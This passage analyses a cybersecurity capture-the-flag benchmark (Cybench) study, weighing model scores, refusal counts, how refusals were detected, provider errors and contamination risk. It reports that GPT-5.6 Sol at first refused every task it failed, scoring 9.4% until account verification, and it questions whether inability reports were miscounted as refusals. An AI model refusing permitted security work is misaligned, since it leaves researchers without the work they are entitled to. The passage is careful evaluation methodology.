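Safeguards matter most for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 9.4% at first, and all its failures were refusals. After OpenAI verified the researchers' account, Sol scored 87.2%. Kassianik and colleagues don't attribute the whole rise to verification, because the date and possibly the provider's systems had also changed. Their caution is reasonable, since GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 79.5% to 72.6% between the same two rounds, which verification alone doesn't obviously explain.

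GPT-5.5's score also depends on how the researchers detected refusals. Their detector matches phrases that express inability as well as refusal, and it ends a run at the first match. An agent that honestly reported that it was unable to find the flag could therefore be counted as refusing. All seven of GPT-5.5's failures were counted as refusals, but this doesn't establish that the model could have solved every challenge it was willing to try. Someone would have to read the seven transcripts to know whether the model refused or reported a failure to find the flag.

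Technical errors have a smaller effect. MiniMax M3 scored 76.5% with six provider errors counted as failures, and would score about 81% if those runs were excluded. The 76.5% figure is the right one for judging the whole service, while 81% is closer to the model's skill.

The comparison between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek v4 Flash passes most of the checks. Both models had the same challenges, tools, limit and scoring, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. This is evidence that GPT-5.5 does better on these challenges at $2.10 per attempt, unless contamination helped one model more than the other. That could have happened because Cybench's tasks come from public competitions, and the study has no test that could rule it out.
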